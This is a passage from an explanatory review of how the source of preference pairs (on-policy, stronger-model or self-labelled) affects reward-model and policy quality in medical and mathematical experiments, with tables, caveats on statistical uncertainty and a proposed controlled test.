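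This is an argument for on-policy data, meaning judged responses drawn from the policy to be trained. But the starting policy may rarely produce excellent responses, so its samples would contain few comparisons between them. A stronger model can supply those comparisons, but its responses are off-policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two sources on medical questions.

The experiments began with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with little preference training. One reward model was trained on pairs of its responses to about 5,000 prompts, another on pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on both sets. GPT-4.1 supplied all the preferences and later judged the trained policies against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the starting model. The policies were also tested on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria curated by experts.

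| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| The stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on the stronger model's responses alone produced the worst policy by both win rate and HealthBench score. Adding those responses to the policy's own raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs led the reward model to favor superficial features that GPT-4.1 prefers rather than better medical answers.

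That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The combined dataset had twice as many pairs, so some of the higher win rate may come from having more data. With 1,000 test prompts, the rise from 26.8% to 30.7% is about two standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs. The combined data also seem to contain no direct comparisons between the two models' responses, since both responses in a pair came from the same model, so the reward model could relate the two groups only through features they shared.

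The same study also shows that the stronger responses did contain useful information. The researchers used them to refine rubrics, weighted checklists of what a good answer to each prompt should include, rather than to train a reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote each rubric, then compared pairs of strong responses and added criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, two responses scored equally until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for mentioning urgent brain imaging, which only one of them did.

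A policy trained with rubrics written from the prompts alone scored 0.300 on HealthBench. The score rose to 0.316 when GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics with one pair of strong responses, and to 0.351 with four pairs drawn from 16 models. The win rate rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. The responses were still off-policy, but rubrics about imaging and diagnosis can't reward a response for matching Gemini's style. GPT-4.1 also drew on medical knowledge from its own training, so the experiment doesn't purely compare two ways to use the same data.

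### The same comparison in mathematics

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for on-policy data. Unlike the usual Bradley–Terry scorer, their reward model is a language model that reasons in writing about a solution before scoring it. They trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to judge solutions written by different models. An AI teacher labelled each solution correct or incorrect. They then used each version to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

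| Reward model | Policy's average on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| No policy training | 35.2% |
| Judge without extra training | 41.9% |
| Judge trained on a weaker model's solutions | 41.1% |
| Judge trained on a stronger model's solutions | 40.4% |
| Judge trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4% |

Each of the three trained judges became more accurate on new solutions from the same source as its training data. But only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions produced a better policy than the judge without extra training. Tests on held-out ratings can mislead recommender developers in the same way.

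The size of the advantage is uncertain. Nearly all of the difference between the on-policy judge and the judge trained on the weaker model's solutions comes from two of the five contests. The on-policy judge did slightly worse on two others.

Mathematical solutions are right or wrong, so differences in raters' taste can't explain these results. Selective labelling is also unlikely to explain them, because the teacher labelled solutions from every source in the same way. A more likely explanation is that models make different kinds of mistakes, and a judge trained on one model's mistakes won't necessarily recognise another's.

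### Updating the reward model without new judgements

Fresh human judgements are expensive, so some researchers try to update the reward model without them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, describe a method called SAVE that uses the reward model's own scores. At each step of policy training:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
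2. An extra output of the reward model estimates the average score for that prompt.
3. The software labels responses above this estimate as good and those below it as bad, leaving out any that are too close to call.
4. Training pushes the scores of the two groups further apart, and the updated reward model then trains the policy.

Average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The policies' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, also rose, from 51.7% to 54.2%.

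No one judges the new responses, so the reward model learns nothing new about people's preferences from them. The method fills in each missing judgement with the reward model's own prediction. This can make the model's existing distinctions clearer and more consistent, which may explain the modest improvement. But in the earlier example, where the unfamiliar response scored 3 and most responses scored 1, SAVE would label the unfamiliar response as good and push its score higher.

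Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a training step that raises the policy's expected reward also raises the reward model's training loss, so policy training can supply difficult examples for the reward model. One of these conditions is that policy training exposes the reward model's errors, which is much of what a developer would want the proof to show. The loss in the proof also uses the reward model's own labels, so reducing it doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human opinion. A developer could use the same procedure to find informative responses and then send some of them to people to label.

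### When new candidates help

The results of the value experiments and the medical experiment seem to conflict. Candidate responses outside a model's usual range greatly improved what it learned about values, but responses from a stronger model did little or nothing to improve medical quality.

Off-policy data cannot be the whole explanation. In the value experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the diverse candidates, but the 8-billion-parameter model learned from them at least as well, with an average win rate of 77% over the three training methods, compared with 73% for the larger model. The candidates were atypical even for the larger model, which wrote them under a special instruction.

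Using many different models is not enough either. The PRISM responses came from 21 models and surely differed in length, tone and formatting, but they mostly expressed similar values. A reward model trained on comparisons between them could learn a lot about style but little about whether a rater wanted a religious or a secular reply.

It seems to matter whether the candidates differ in the features that raters care about, and whether those features vary separately from everything else. The instruction to represent diverse values made the responses differ in values. Because the responses came from a single model, their style was roughly the same. In the medical experiment, both responses in each strong pair also came from one model, but they were often good in the same ways. If two answers both give the right diagnosis and treatment, a rater may choose between them on presentation, and a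 reward model trained on such choices will learn about presentation.

This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it directly. They used different subjects, labels and training methods, and the value experiments had no independent measure comparable to HealthBench. The combined medical data would have looked like a success if GPT-4.1 had been the only judge. Some of the large gains in the value experiments could be similarly superficial, for instance if the trained models mentioned family or faith where it didn't belong.

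Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that other teams have trained good Bradley–Terry reward models on off-policy responses, using up to 20 million examples. With that many examples from varied sources, a feature such as Gemini's style is less likely to coincide with quality throughout the data. Developers in a specialised field such as medicine may have only a few thousand prompts, so they have to choose their comparisons more carefully.

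A direct test would give one group of human raters pairs of responses that differ in one important feature, such as whether a medical answer recommends the right scan, but are similar in length and style. Another group would judge the same number of ordinary pairs from the current policy. If the explanation is right, a reward model trained on the controlled pairs should do better on independent medical tests than one trained on the ordinary pairs, even if its win rate with an AI judge is no higher.
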